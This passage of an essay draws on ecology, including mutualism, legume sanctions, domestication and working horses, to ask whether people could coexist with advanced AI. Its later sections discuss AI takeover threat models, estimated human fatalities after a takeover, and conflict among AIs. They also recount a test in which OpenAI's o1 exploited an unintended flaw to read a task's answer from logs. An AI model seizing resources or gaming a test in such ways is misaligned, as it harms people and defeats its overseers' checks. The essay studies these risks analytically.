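Fire can also be a result of the extinctions. Sandom and colleagues describe a record from north-eastern Australia in which large animals declined after people arrived but before the vegetation changed. With fewer animals to eat them, plants would have built up as fuel. The fires followed the loss of the animals, but someone who had only the charcoal and evidence of the extinctions might conclude that fire had caused them.

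Svenning and colleagues doubt that habitat change, disease or introduced predators such as dogs were the main cause, because none of these explains why the losses fell so heavily on large animals in so many different habitats. Hunting does explain this, because large species grow slowly and so take longer to replace the animals killed. But habitat change probably mattered a lot in some places, and it could also have harmed animals that people seldom hunted.

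Other species, including large scavenging birds and some dung beetles, died out because they depended on the megafauna. The loss of prey probably also contributed to the extinction of the sabre-toothed cats. A few large animals survived in domesticated form because people found them more useful alive. The aurochs, the wild ox of Europe and Asia, is extinct, but more than a billion cattle are descended from it.

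## When two species come to depend on each other

Cattle now weigh about seven times as much as all wild mammals combined, because people have had a reason to keep breeding them. Richards and colleagues' case for coexistence relies on a similar relationship, in which AI would continue to need people. Whether that relationship would protect people depends on what keeps a mutualism going and what the weaker partner gives up to stay in it.

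### What keeps partners cooperating

Mutualism is harder to explain than competition, because a partner that takes the benefit and gives less in return usually does better, at least at first. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* notes that selection favours partners that invest as little as possible. Biologists use the word "cheat" for a partner that takes without giving. The term doesn't imply intent, and most of the cheats they study are microbes and insects.

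Cheating isn't a problem when an organism gives up nothing by helping its partner. *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* (2011) gives the example of bacteria that live on fungus-farming ants and make antibiotics that keep disease out of the ants' fungus gardens. The antibiotics probably also help the bacteria against their own competitors, so a bacterium that stopped making them would mostly harm itself.

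Two species can keep helping each other, even when helping uses up resources, if each gives more to the partners that give more. Biologists call this *partner choice*. According to *Coevolution and the Effects of Climate Change on Interacting Species*, barrel medic, a small relative of clover, supplies the most carbohydrate to the root fungi that benefit it most, and the fungi associate only with the roots that supply the most carbohydrate. A host can also cut off supplies to a partner that has stopped helping, which is called a *sanction*.

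Partners' interests align more closely when they reproduce together. If a microbe passes only from a host to the host's offspring, its descendants survive only if the host breeds, so harming the host rarely benefits the microbe. But the mix of offspring that most benefits the microbe may differ from the one that most benefits the host. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium common in insects, passes through mothers but not fathers, and some strains skew their hosts' broods towards daughters.

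A lack of alternatives also keeps partners together, but it does not protect them equally. A species that can't find another partner will stay even on bad terms, and it is safe only if the other species has no alternative either.

### How legumes treat bacteria that stop helping

Peas, beans, clover and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in root swellings called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with carbon. One plant usually houses several strains, and peas cannot distinguish strains that fix nitrogen well from those that fix it poorly when the bacteria first enter.

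In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003) tested how soybeans respond to bacteria that supply no nitrogen. They replaced the air with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so that a normally helpful strain had no nitrogen to fix. The bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half in tests on whole plants, half of a root system and single nodules. The plants seem to have caused this drop by reducing the bacteria's oxygen supply.

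A simple calculation shows why a penalty of that size matters. Suppose that fixing nitrogen costs a bacterium a fraction c of the offspring it could otherwise have, and that a sanction costs a cheat a fraction s. A helpful bacterium then leaves 1 − c offspring for every 1 − s that a cheat leaves, so helping pays when

s > c

With s at one-half, cheating fails unless fixing nitrogen costs a bacterium more than half of its offspring.

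Sanctions don't always work this well. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* cites several reports of bacteria that reproduced normally in their nodules even though they had lost the ability to fix nitrogen. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) found in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* that peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells. A poor strain might therefore escape by sharing a nodule with a good one.

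A partner can also lose support without doing any worse than before. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, compared three nearly identical strains that fixed nitrogen at 100, 67 and 43 per cent of the normal rate. They measured nodule size, which reflects how much carbon the plant supplies. The 67 per cent strain's nodules were about the same size whether it had the plant to itself or shared it with the 43 per cent strain, but they were smaller when it shared the plant with the 100 per cent strain. Nodule size depended on which strains were present across the whole root system, even when the strains grew in separate pots.

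The poorest strain's nodules grew larger the more of them it occupied, probably because a plant that needs nitrogen would harm itself by cutting off most of the bacteria that supply it. Kiers (2006) found that sanctions became harsher when plants were given nitrate, which they can use directly and which made them less dependent on their bacteria.

The two sides also evolve at very different speeds. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* notes that rhizobia can divide within hours while their hosts take months or years to reproduce, so cheats are much more likely to arise among the bacteria. If the same holds for people and AI, the AI is more likely to produce cheats, because software can change far faster than people do.

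### Mitochondria

Mitochondria, which release energy from food in nearly all complex cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. Biologists disagree about whether those bacteria started out as parasites. The lineage has been very successful, and almost every animal, plant and fungus carries mitochondria.

In exchange, mitochondria lost the ability to live alone. Free-living bacteria usually have thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have 37. The rest have disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, which now encodes nearly all the proteins that mitochondria need. The cell also regulates when mitochondria divide and breaks down damaged ones. *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* notes that in partnerships of this kind, often only the smaller partner loses its independence.

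Most host cells would also die without their mitochondria, and that mutual need has made the partnership very stable, though not unbreakable. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, had lost its mitochondria entirely. It gets its energy in other ways, and genes it acquired from other bacteria had taken over the one essential function its mitochondria still performed.

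### How mutualisms end

*Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) distinguishes three ways a mutualism can break down. One partner may start to exploit the other, switch to a new partner, or live without one.

Theorists have focused most on exploitation. *Multiple Coexisting Species and the First Known Case of a Cheater* describes a moth whose relatives pollinate trees and, as caterpillars, eat some of the seeds. This species has stopped pollinating and lost the pollen-carrying hairs on its mouthparts, but its caterpillars still depend on the tree. But such cases may be unusual. In 2006, Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms reviewed family trees of mutualists and found relatively few shifts to parasitism and many more lineages that had returned to living on their own.

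The best-studied case of abandonment is plants' loss of arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which bring them phosphorus from the soil. Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues traced this loss through 3,736 species of seed plant in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (2018). Most lineages have kept the fungi for more than 350 million years, but plants have completely lost them about 25 times. The loss lasted only where the plants had another source of nutrients. Some had turned to different fungi or to nitrogen-fixing bacteria, and others caught insects, became parasites or grew dense clusters of fine roots. Plants with neither the fungi nor a substitute had all lost the fungi within the past 30 million years, which suggests that such lineages either find a substitute or die out.

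This is good evidence that two species can stay together for a very long time because they need each other, and that the need ends when a substitute appears. The fungi cannot live without plants, but they survived these losses because they had many other hosts. A partner that depended on a single host would have died out.

A substitute can also damage a partnership without ending it. At a research station in Michigan, scientists have fertilised six plots with nitrogen since 1989 and left six neighbouring plots unfertilised. After 33 years, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026, *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*) added soil from the plots to pots of unfertilised clover. Clover that received microbes from the fertilised plots grew 55 per cent less. Its main bacterial partner was about a third as common in the fertilised soil, and a low-quality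 version of the genes for the partnership was more than 28 times as common in the nodules.

Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half the loss to each change, though their evidence for the second is weaker. They don't yet know why the good partners declined. Harsher sanctions like those Kiers found should have favoured these partners, so something else, such as competition from other soil bacteria, may have mattered more. The clover's loss became obvious only when the plant had to grow without fertiliser.

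### Mutualism between close competitors

Most well-known mutualisms are between very different organisms. Hoeksema and Bruna (2000) list hummingbirds and flowers, animals and their gut microbes, and plants and the ants that guard them. Each partner provides something the other cannot easily get for itself. Two species with high niche overlap need the same things, so they usually have little to exchange.

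A stronger newcomer seems rarely to form a mutualism with the resident it most resembles, though it is hard to estimate how often this happens. Grey squirrels never came to need red ones, and nothing suggests that modern humans came to need Neanderthals. Some close relatives do cooperate. Several species of poisonous *Heliconius* butterfly, for example, share the same warning colours, so fewer of each species die while predators learn to avoid them. But when one social insect comes to depend on a similar one, it is often as a parasite. Ants that live off the labour of other ants tend to be closely related to their hosts, a pattern that entomologists call Emery's rule.

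Even very different organisms do not usually start out as mutualists. *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* reconstructs 42 times that free-living bacteria began living with animals, plants or other hosts. The bacteria began as parasites in 32 cases and as mutualists in nine. The sample included only bacteria with sequenced genomes, which probably exaggerates the share of parasites, because researchers have concentrated on bacteria that cause disease. *Coevolutionary transitions from antagonism to mutualism explained by the Co-Opted Antagonist Hypothesis* notes that many relationships that are now mutualistic probably began with one species harming the other.

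Wolves may be the best example of a resident that resembled a stronger newcomer and became its partner. When modern humans spread across Eurasia, wolves already lived there and hunted many of the same large animals, also in groups. By at least 14,000 years ago, some wolves had become dogs. People treated most other wolves as rivals and killed them.

### Cattle, dogs and horses

Domestication has greatly increased the numbers of the animals people kept, while their wild relatives have fared much worse. The figures below are approximate. The range for dogs, which includes strays, comes from Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

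| Domestic animal | Number today | Wild relative | Number today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 1.5 billion | Aurochs | Extinct since 1627 |
| Dog | 700 million to 1 billion | Grey wolf | 200,000 to 250,000 |
| Horse | 60 million | Przewalski's horse | 2,000 to 3,000 |

The survival of cattle did not help the aurochs and probably harmed it. Farmers took over its habitat for crops and grazing, and hunters killed many of the remaining animals. The direct wild ancestor of domestic horses has also disappeared. Przewalski's horse, a separate branch, died out in the wild in the 1960s and survives because zoos bred it from about a dozen captured animals. In each case people preserved the part of the lineage that was useful to them.

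In 1997 Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large plant-eating land mammal that people might have domesticated, of which they had domesticated only 14. Someone who looked only at farm animals would therefore overestimate how often being useful to people saves a species.

Humans control the breeding of cattle more than that of dogs. Farmers decide which cattle breed, castrate most of the males they don't need for breeding, and often use artificial insemination. Most dogs probably roam and choose their own mates, although they still live largely on human food and waste. Domestication has changed both animals physically. Cattle, for instance, have brains about a quarter smaller than those of aurochs, relative to body size.

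A growing population can also consist of animals with short or poor lives. Cattle can live for about 20 years, but farmers usually send those raised for beef to slaughter before they are three. Unlike wild animals, many farm animals are given food, veterinary care and protection from predators, but only as far as their owners find it profitable or feel bound by law or conscience. Many pet dogs do much better, because their owners value them for their company rather than for what they produce.

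### The weight of people, livestock and wild mammals

Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimated the total weight of the world's mammals.

| Group | Weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| of which cattle | 420 |
| People | 390 |
| Wild sea mammals | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 |
| Dogs | 20 |

Wild land mammals could weigh from 13 to 38 million tonnes in total. The range is wide because researchers have worldwide counts for only about 6 per cent of the species. Even if the highest estimate is right, livestock would outweigh them by more than 16 to 1.

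The same research group has since extended the estimates back to 1850. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), the total mass of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million since then. The mass of people and domestic mammals has grown to about 1.1 billion tonnes.

People took over the share of wild mammals and also increased the total weight of land mammals. Our World in Data puts that total at about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, when nearly all land mammals were wild, and at roughly 1.1 billion today. Fertiliser, fossil fuels and more productive crops made most of the increase possible. A successor can therefore greatly increase the total food supply while the species around it end up with less than before.

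Some wild species do well without being of much use to people. White-tailed deer in North America have recovered dramatically over the past century and now number about 45 million, close to their number before European colonisation. Deer can live on farmland and in suburbs, and people have removed many of the wolves that ate them.

### Working horses after the tractor

Horses had been useful to people for thousands of years when engines began to replace them, so they are a test of what happens when a species stops being useful. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million by 1954, when they had about 4.1 million horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026). *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a government report (Csorba, 1959), traces the animals' decline.

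| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) | Average yearly decline since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 | |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 3% |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 3% |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 6% |
| 1958 | 3.3 | 10% |

Horses could still pull a plough as well as before, but like the middling strain of bacteria in the pea experiment, they lost their place because something better was available. Tractors were faster, and a study in the South in 1943 found that replacing mules with tractors cut the operating costs of some jobs by up to half.

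The early decline in horse numbers required very little killing. If a horse lives for about 20 years, roughly 5 per cent of a herd dies each year, so farmers could shrink the herd by 3 per cent a year just by breeding fewer foals. In 1940 the number of horses killed for animal food was only 6 per cent of that year's fall in the population, but between 1948 and 1958 slaughter averaged about 40 per cent of the fall. Some 2.7 million horses were killed in that later period, and most became dog and cat food.

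Mules had even less control over their future, because they are almost always sterile and someone has to mate a donkey with a horse to produce each one. American farms had 5.9 million mules at their peak in 1925, according to *Show Less Horses*, a newspaper notice from 1944. Once farmers stopped breeding them, the population could not sustain itself. People are in a much stronger position than horses or mules in this respect, since they decide for themselves whether to have children.

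For a while, small cotton and tobacco farms in the South kept using horses and mules because labour was cheap and many farmers could not afford a tractor. The south-eastern states' share of the country's horses and mules rose from 17 per cent in 1920 to more than 38 per cent in 1958. But in 1956, about two-thirds of the American farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year.

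Horses never came close to extinction in the United States. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* reports that their numbers reached a low in the 1970s and then slowly recovered, with 3.7 million horses, mules and donkeys on farms in 2002. Americans now keep most of their horses for riding, sport and company. Many of these horses have easier lives than those that pulled nineteenth-century streetcars, which often lasted only about five years at the work. Losing their role as workers greatly reduced the number of horses, but it did not necessarily make life worse for those that remained.

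Tens of thousands of horses, descended from escaped domestic animals, live without owners on public land in the western United States. They find their own food and mates, and their herds can grow by 15 to 20 per cent a year. The federal government sets a limit on their numbers, and in most years it rounds up and removes thousands of them.

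## Whether people and AI would need the same resources

The US government limits the number of wild horses partly because they eat grass and drink water that ranchers want for cattle. People who lost their jobs to AI would also keep needing land, water and energy. The threat to them from competition would depend on how much of those resources AI needed too.

### What people and AI need

| Resource | People | AI | Where the needs meet |
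|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food, fuel and electricity | Electricity | Power grids, and sunlit land that could hold crops or solar panels |
| Land | Farms, homes and forests | Data centres, power plants and mines | Flat land near water and power lines |
| Water | Drinking, washing and irrigation | Cooling and power generation | Dry regions |
| Materials | Metals for buildings, vehicles and grids | Silicon, copper and scarcer metals such as gallium | Copper and other metals |
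| Income | Wages, pensions and profits | Revenue to pay for chips and power | Work that both can do |

People also need breathable air and a climate that crops can tolerate. AI needs neither, and oxygen and damp corrode its machines.

The overlap in income is high because developers build AI to do work that people are paid for. The overlap in physical resources is lower, but even an AI with purely digital aims would need some of the resources people use. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such an AI to people who dig giant pits for copper because they want things made of metal, not because they care about the ore itself.

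### How much data centres use now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly 3 per cent of the world total. The best official source for water and land is *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026). The table compares these figures with human use. Its world electricity total comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks* (2026), and its totals for fresh water and farmland are rounded from UN statistics.

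| Resource | Data centres | All human use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2025 | 485 TWh | 28,600 TWh | 1.7% |
| Water, 2030 forecast | 9.3 cubic kilometres | About 4,000 cubic kilometres a year | 0.2% |
| Land, 2030 forecast | 14,500 square kilometres | About 48 million square kilometres of farmland | 0.03% |

The IEA's own figure for the 2025 electricity share is slightly lower, at 1.5 per cent. Data centres also handle email, banking and video, so all these numbers overstate AI's use of resources. However, the numbers leave out most of the mining and manufacturing needed to make the chips.

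UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), the press release for the UN University report, says that the water would meet the basic household needs of 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa. That is about 20 litres per person a day, and farming uses far more of the world's water than households do, so the comparison is consistent with the 0.2 per cent figure. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more than data centres to the rise in electricity use in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

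Overlap can be much higher locally. Data centres used 21 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all its urban households combined. A company was planning a water-intensive data centre in Uruguay in the same year that a drought emptied Montevideo's reservoirs and made its tap water unsafe to drink.

The small global shares could also grow quickly. The energy needed for each AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people have found so many new uses for AI that total energy use keeps rising. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 17 per cent a year, in 26 years it would equal the whole world's use in 2025. This calculation is not a forecast, and shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections already limit growth.

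### Deserts and space

The overlap might stay small if AI's industry grew mainly where people do not live. In *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay written with the AI model Claude, the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi starts from Gause's experiments and identifies land as the contested resource. People use it for crops, and AI would use it for solar panels. In the extreme case, panels would cover the planet and all life would die out. Bardi expects AI to stop well short of that, just as trees stop at the treeline and grass grows on the slopes above.

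Solar panels work best in deserts such as the Sahara and the Atacama, where few people live. They do worse in monsoon regions, in the far north and in rainforests, where clouds cut their output by 40 to 60 per cent. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people.

He also expects AI to move most of its industry into space, where there is no night or cloud and a solar panel receives 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on Earth. The Moon, Mars and the asteroids could supply many of the minerals, and their weaker gravity would make them cheaper to export. Contributors to online forums add that mud, ice and weather make Earth a poor place for machines.

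Trees cannot grow above the treeline, but solar panels do work under clouds, which weakens the treeline comparison. Bardi's boundary marks where another panel stops being worth its cost, so it would move as panels became cheaper or AI needed more power, and he accepts that AI could build beyond this boundary. The move to space might also come late, since an industry that starts on Earth will tend to use Earth first. For example, people still mine Australia even though they know the asteroid belt holds far more metal.

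Even if Bardi is right, people would give up a great deal. He expects AI to mine most of the remaining minerals, leaving a smaller human population to recycle the ruins of its cities.

### Why a vast Solar System might not protect Earth

Even if AI moved to space, its needs would still overlap with people's, because people's food depends on sunlight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). An advanced industry might surround the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so letting that light through would mean giving up very little energy, but an AI would still need a reason to do it. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, the same fraction of his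 $170 billion fortune.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, also from the book's companion, adds practical difficulties. Collectors nearer the Sun normally orbit faster than Earth, so keeping a gap lined up with Earth would take deliberate engineering. The collectors would also give off enough infrared heat to cook the planet unless something directed it elsewhere. Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, think AI might use up Earth before then, for example by boiling off the oceans to cool its computers. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, so an AI that wanted matter would have another reason to take the Sun apart.

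People might hope to buy the sunlight they need. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries need hot dogs and buns, and trade cuts the stronger country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker country's from 50 to 45. But the principle assumes that both parties continue to exist. It does not guarantee that the weaker party's work will be worth more than the resources that keep it alive. Once farmers had tractors, the work of most farm horses was no longer worth the hay they ate.

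The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. Ordinary solar panels covering half of that would produce an average of about 38 kilowatts, enough to run roughly 20 of today's largest AI chips. To live by trade alone, a person would have to do something that AI buyers valued more than the output of those chips, which could be hard.

### The low cost of sparing people

The same tiny fraction can support the opposite conclusion, because an AI would need only a slight reason to spare people. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably delay AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The main loss would be the distant galaxies that move out of reach during the delay as the universe expands. The philosopher Toby Ord has put that loss at about one part in five billion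 a year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature and many other aims that bring them no material gain. He concludes that even a slight preference for or against people would matter more than anything an AI could gain by taking their resources.

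Soares thinks that building an AI that cares slightly about people is almost as hard as building one that cares fully. Such an AI might also care about something only roughly like people, and replace them with a version it preferred. He and Yudkowsky point out that hardly anyone feeds the nearest anthill, although the sugar would cost almost nothing. But most people also leave an anthill alone unless it is in the way, so the comparison is most worrying if AI's industry would eventually need the whole planet.

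An AI could also spare people in very different ways, and those that use the fewest resources would preserve the least of people's present lives. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight concern for people might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Supplying 8 billion bodies with the 100 watts each needs would take 800 gigawatts. On the assumptions above, leaving people their cropland would mean giving up nearly 400 times as much solar power.

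Greenblatt guesses that if AIs took over against their developers' intentions, humans would have about a one in four chance of going extinct, and that on average about half of all people would die. He calls the topic very speculative. His figures assume an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough.

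### What AI would have to want

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains how aims that seem compatible can still lead to conflict. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but they become rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy. This follows if each pursues its goal without limit, but not necessarily if a goal is easy to satisfy or concerns only the near future, or if a system carries out familiar tasks without looking for new ways to gain power.

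Yudkowsky doubts that modest AIs would stay the norm, because companies would replace them with more ambitious, more profitable ones. As early evidence of persistence, he cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server that had failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test system, launched a new copy of the server and read the answer from its logs. This shows that the model was resourceful on a set task, which is very different from wanting unlimited energy.

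Bardi's argument holds only if AI's demand for resources levels off, or moves into space before AI's industry has taken what people need on Earth. Yudkowsky's requires at least one very powerful AI with open-ended aims and no concern for people, and nobody able to stop it. For Greenblatt and Christiano to be right, an AI must care a little about living people in particular, and be patient enough to act on that concern.

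### Many AIs in balance

Dozens of species of plankton can coexist in a lake, partly because changing conditions favour different species in turn. Some contributors to AI forums have suggested that many AIs with different aims might similarly leave room for people. People would benefit in the same way only if some conditions regularly favoured them over every AI. If changing conditions favoured only different AIs in turn, each AI lineage might recover after becoming rare, while people could not. A greater variety of AIs could even leave people less room, because some might specialise in resources that the others ignored.

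A political version of the idea relies on checks and balances. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to the hope in *Gaming the Future* that a variety of AIs will restrain one another as the branches of the US government do. The post warns that AIs might cooperate well among themselves and still treat people as an unchecked government would. European powers behaved this way in the late nineteenth century, keeping a rough balance with one another while they divided up most of Africa.

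Rivalry could also make an AI lose much more by sparing people. Suppose two AIs each control half of an industry that doubles in size every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its rival becomes twice its size and its share falls from a half to a third. If both paused for that month, together they would lose almost nothing. Christiano considers conflict among AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover.

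A balance of power among AIs would help people if at least one powerful AI wanted them to survive. The others might lose less by giving up Earth than by fighting over it, but the AIs would have to be able to make an agreement and trust one another to keep it.

### Damage to the environment

AI could harm people without using anything they need. Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate long before anyone built a Dyson sphere. Waste heat alone could do this. One extra watt of heat per square metre of Earth's surface would total 510 terawatts, about 25 times humanity's present energy use, and would have nearly half the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. If data centres' energy use grew by 17 per cent a year, it would reach that level in about 58 years. Ground-based solar panels would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed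 much of that sunlight anyway, but nuclear reactors or power beamed from space would add the full amount.

Competition theory can easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose AI and people each limit themselves with a strength of 1, AI's pollution limits people with a strength of 1.2, and people limit AI with a strength of only 0.0001. The niche overlap is then √(1.2 × 0.0001), or about 0.011, which looks very safe because it would allow coexistence at a fitness ratio of up to 91. But the fitness ratio is √(1.2/0.0001), or about 110, so people die out. A low overlap doesn't protect people when the harm runs almost entirely one way. They survive only if AI limits them less than it limits itself.

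Bardi hopes AI would protect the climate because living cells might make some organic compounds better than machines could. But a few sealed farms or laboratories might be enough to make those compounds, so needing them is a weak reason for AI to look after a whole planet.

### Refuges for people

People live on remote islands, in deserts and in the Arctic, so killing all of them would be very hard. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* describes this as a common argument among participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest. It is a good reason to doubt that a single disaster would wipe out humanity, but a weaker reason to doubt that steady pressure from a lineage that can go anywhere would do so. For example, the sea protected *Homo floresiensis* only until its competitors had boats.

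Living far away would also not protect people from a hotter climate or dimmer sunlight. A bunker might, but its occupants would need power, spare parts and enough people to replace those who died. The shelters Greenblatt imagines would instead last only as long as the AI maintained them, much as red squirrels survive in some woods because people keep trapping the greys.

### How the answer changes as AI improves

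Under Chesson's condition, people could survive less overlap as AI's fitness advantage grew. If AI started out as fit as people and its advantage grew tenfold a year, roughly the rate at which its energy use per task has been falling, the maximum overlap people could survive would be 0.1 after one year and 0.001 after three. Energy per task is only a crude substitute for fitness, and nobody has measured the overlap between people and AI, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a safe margin could disappear.

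People could reduce the overlap by giving up some of what they share with AI, such as paid work, electricity and copper. They would still need fresh water, and sunlit land to grow food, so they could not avoid some overlap if AI also used such land.

The overlap in resources would also change as AI's industry grew. It would probably rise while that industry remained on Earth and fall if most of it moved into space. It would rise again if the industry in space grew large enough to block the Sun. So Bardi's forecast and Yudkowsky's could both come true, one after the other.

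### Ownership and law

The competition equations assume that each species takes what it can reach. AI companies, however, have to buy land, obtain permits and pay for electricity, and governments can refuse them or charge them more. Most of the electricity AI uses also serves people. According to UNRIC, running finished models accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of AI's energy use, and training them accounts for the rest. The present figures therefore mostly reflect people's demand for a service rather than the needs of a rival population.

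Ownership protects the owners better than it protects everyone else. A farmer might gladly sell to a solar company that offers twice what the land earns from wheat. If enough farmers sold, food would become more expensive, and people who owned no land could go hungry even if no one broke a law. Taxes on AI companies could pay for these people's food, as in Moravec's plan for Earth, as long as governments could still collect the taxes.

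Property rights also depend on the stronger party respecting them. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but the land was often worth more to them. In space, most of the rules are still unwritten, and nobody owns the sunlight on its way to Earth. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists how to allocate resources beyond Earth among the questions that law will have to settle, and warns that AI may force decisions much faster than human institutions usually make them.

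## Whether AI's dependence on people would protect them

Even an AI powerful enough to ignore human law might have a practical reason to keep people alive, because someone has to build and repair its machines. Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, made this argument in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that machines would come to rule the Earth and keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. He expected the machines to be kind, since "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". People would go on feeding the machines, repairing them and building new ones.

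Butler expected this protection to last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. He noted that machines were already helping to make other machines and that people had every reason to want more of this. He ended, perhaps in jest, by calling for "war to the death" against the machines.

In the Noema essay, Richards and colleagues compare AI's need for people to people's need for the plants that produce oxygen. People cannot live without plants, but they have still cleared about a third of the world's forests, because enough plants always remained. Needing a group is no reason to spare any particular part of it, or to treat the group better than is necessary to keep it useful. Butler himself imagined people as the machines' "patient slaves".

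### What AI still needs people for

At the end of 2026, AI still cannot maintain itself, but machines have taken over many of the steps involved, especially those done on a computer.

| Need | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry silicon wafers around the factory and help design circuits | Build the factories, and make, install and mend the equipment |
| Power | Balance supply and demand on the grid from minute to minute | Build power stations and repair lines after storms |
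| Repair | Detect faulty chips and move the work to others | Replace the broken hardware |
| Research | Write code, run experiments and prove theorems | Set the goals, pay for the computers and decide what to release |

Repair shows most clearly how the work is divided between machines and people. In 2024 Meta described 54 days of training one of its Llama models on about 16,000 chips. The work stopped unexpectedly 419 times, mostly because of hardware faults. All but three stoppages needed little human effort to resolve, though people still had to replace the dead chips.

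In research, people's share of the work is shrinking quickly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lo and Zhao also used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend their own mathematics.

AI will need people for as long as any essential step requires them. That could be a long time, but the number of people needed could become very small. If robots learned to do 99 of the 100 jobs in a chip factory, the factory would still need people for the last one. Those workers would need food, doctors and schools for their children, so AI would indirectly depend on many others. Nobody knows how large a society it takes to keep making advanced chips, but it is probably much smaller than 8 billion people.

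### When helping people pays

Butler and the Noema essayists assume that an AI that needs people will treat them well. Lo and Zhao asked whether natural selection among AI systems would lead them to treat people well, even if no system understood that it needed them.

In their model, an AI lineage is a family of models that share a way of behaving, and its size is the amount of computing it runs on. A generation is one cycle of training and release, lasting from three months to a year. In each generation, a share f of the lineage's copies help people, and the others put all their resources into making more copies. The outcome depends on these quantities:

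- p is the chance that a shock hits the whole lineage in a given generation. Examples are a flaw in shared software, a power failure or a deliberate shutdown.
- c is the cost of helping, as a share of a copy's resources.
- s is the accuracy of human support. After a shock, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s.
- r is 2s − 1, the difference between those two probabilities. (It is not the growth rate that r stood for in earlier sections.)
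- h is the lineage's capacity to repair itself, relative to the repair that people provide. (It is not the hunting rate of the harvest model.)

In an ordinary generation, the lineage grows in proportion to 1 − cf, so helping slows it down. After a shock, the number of copies that survive is proportional to 1 − s + h + rf, so helping improves recovery. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, and the lineage that wins in the long run is therefore the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

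(1 − p) log(1 − cf) + p log(1 − s + h + rf)

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)h/r

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

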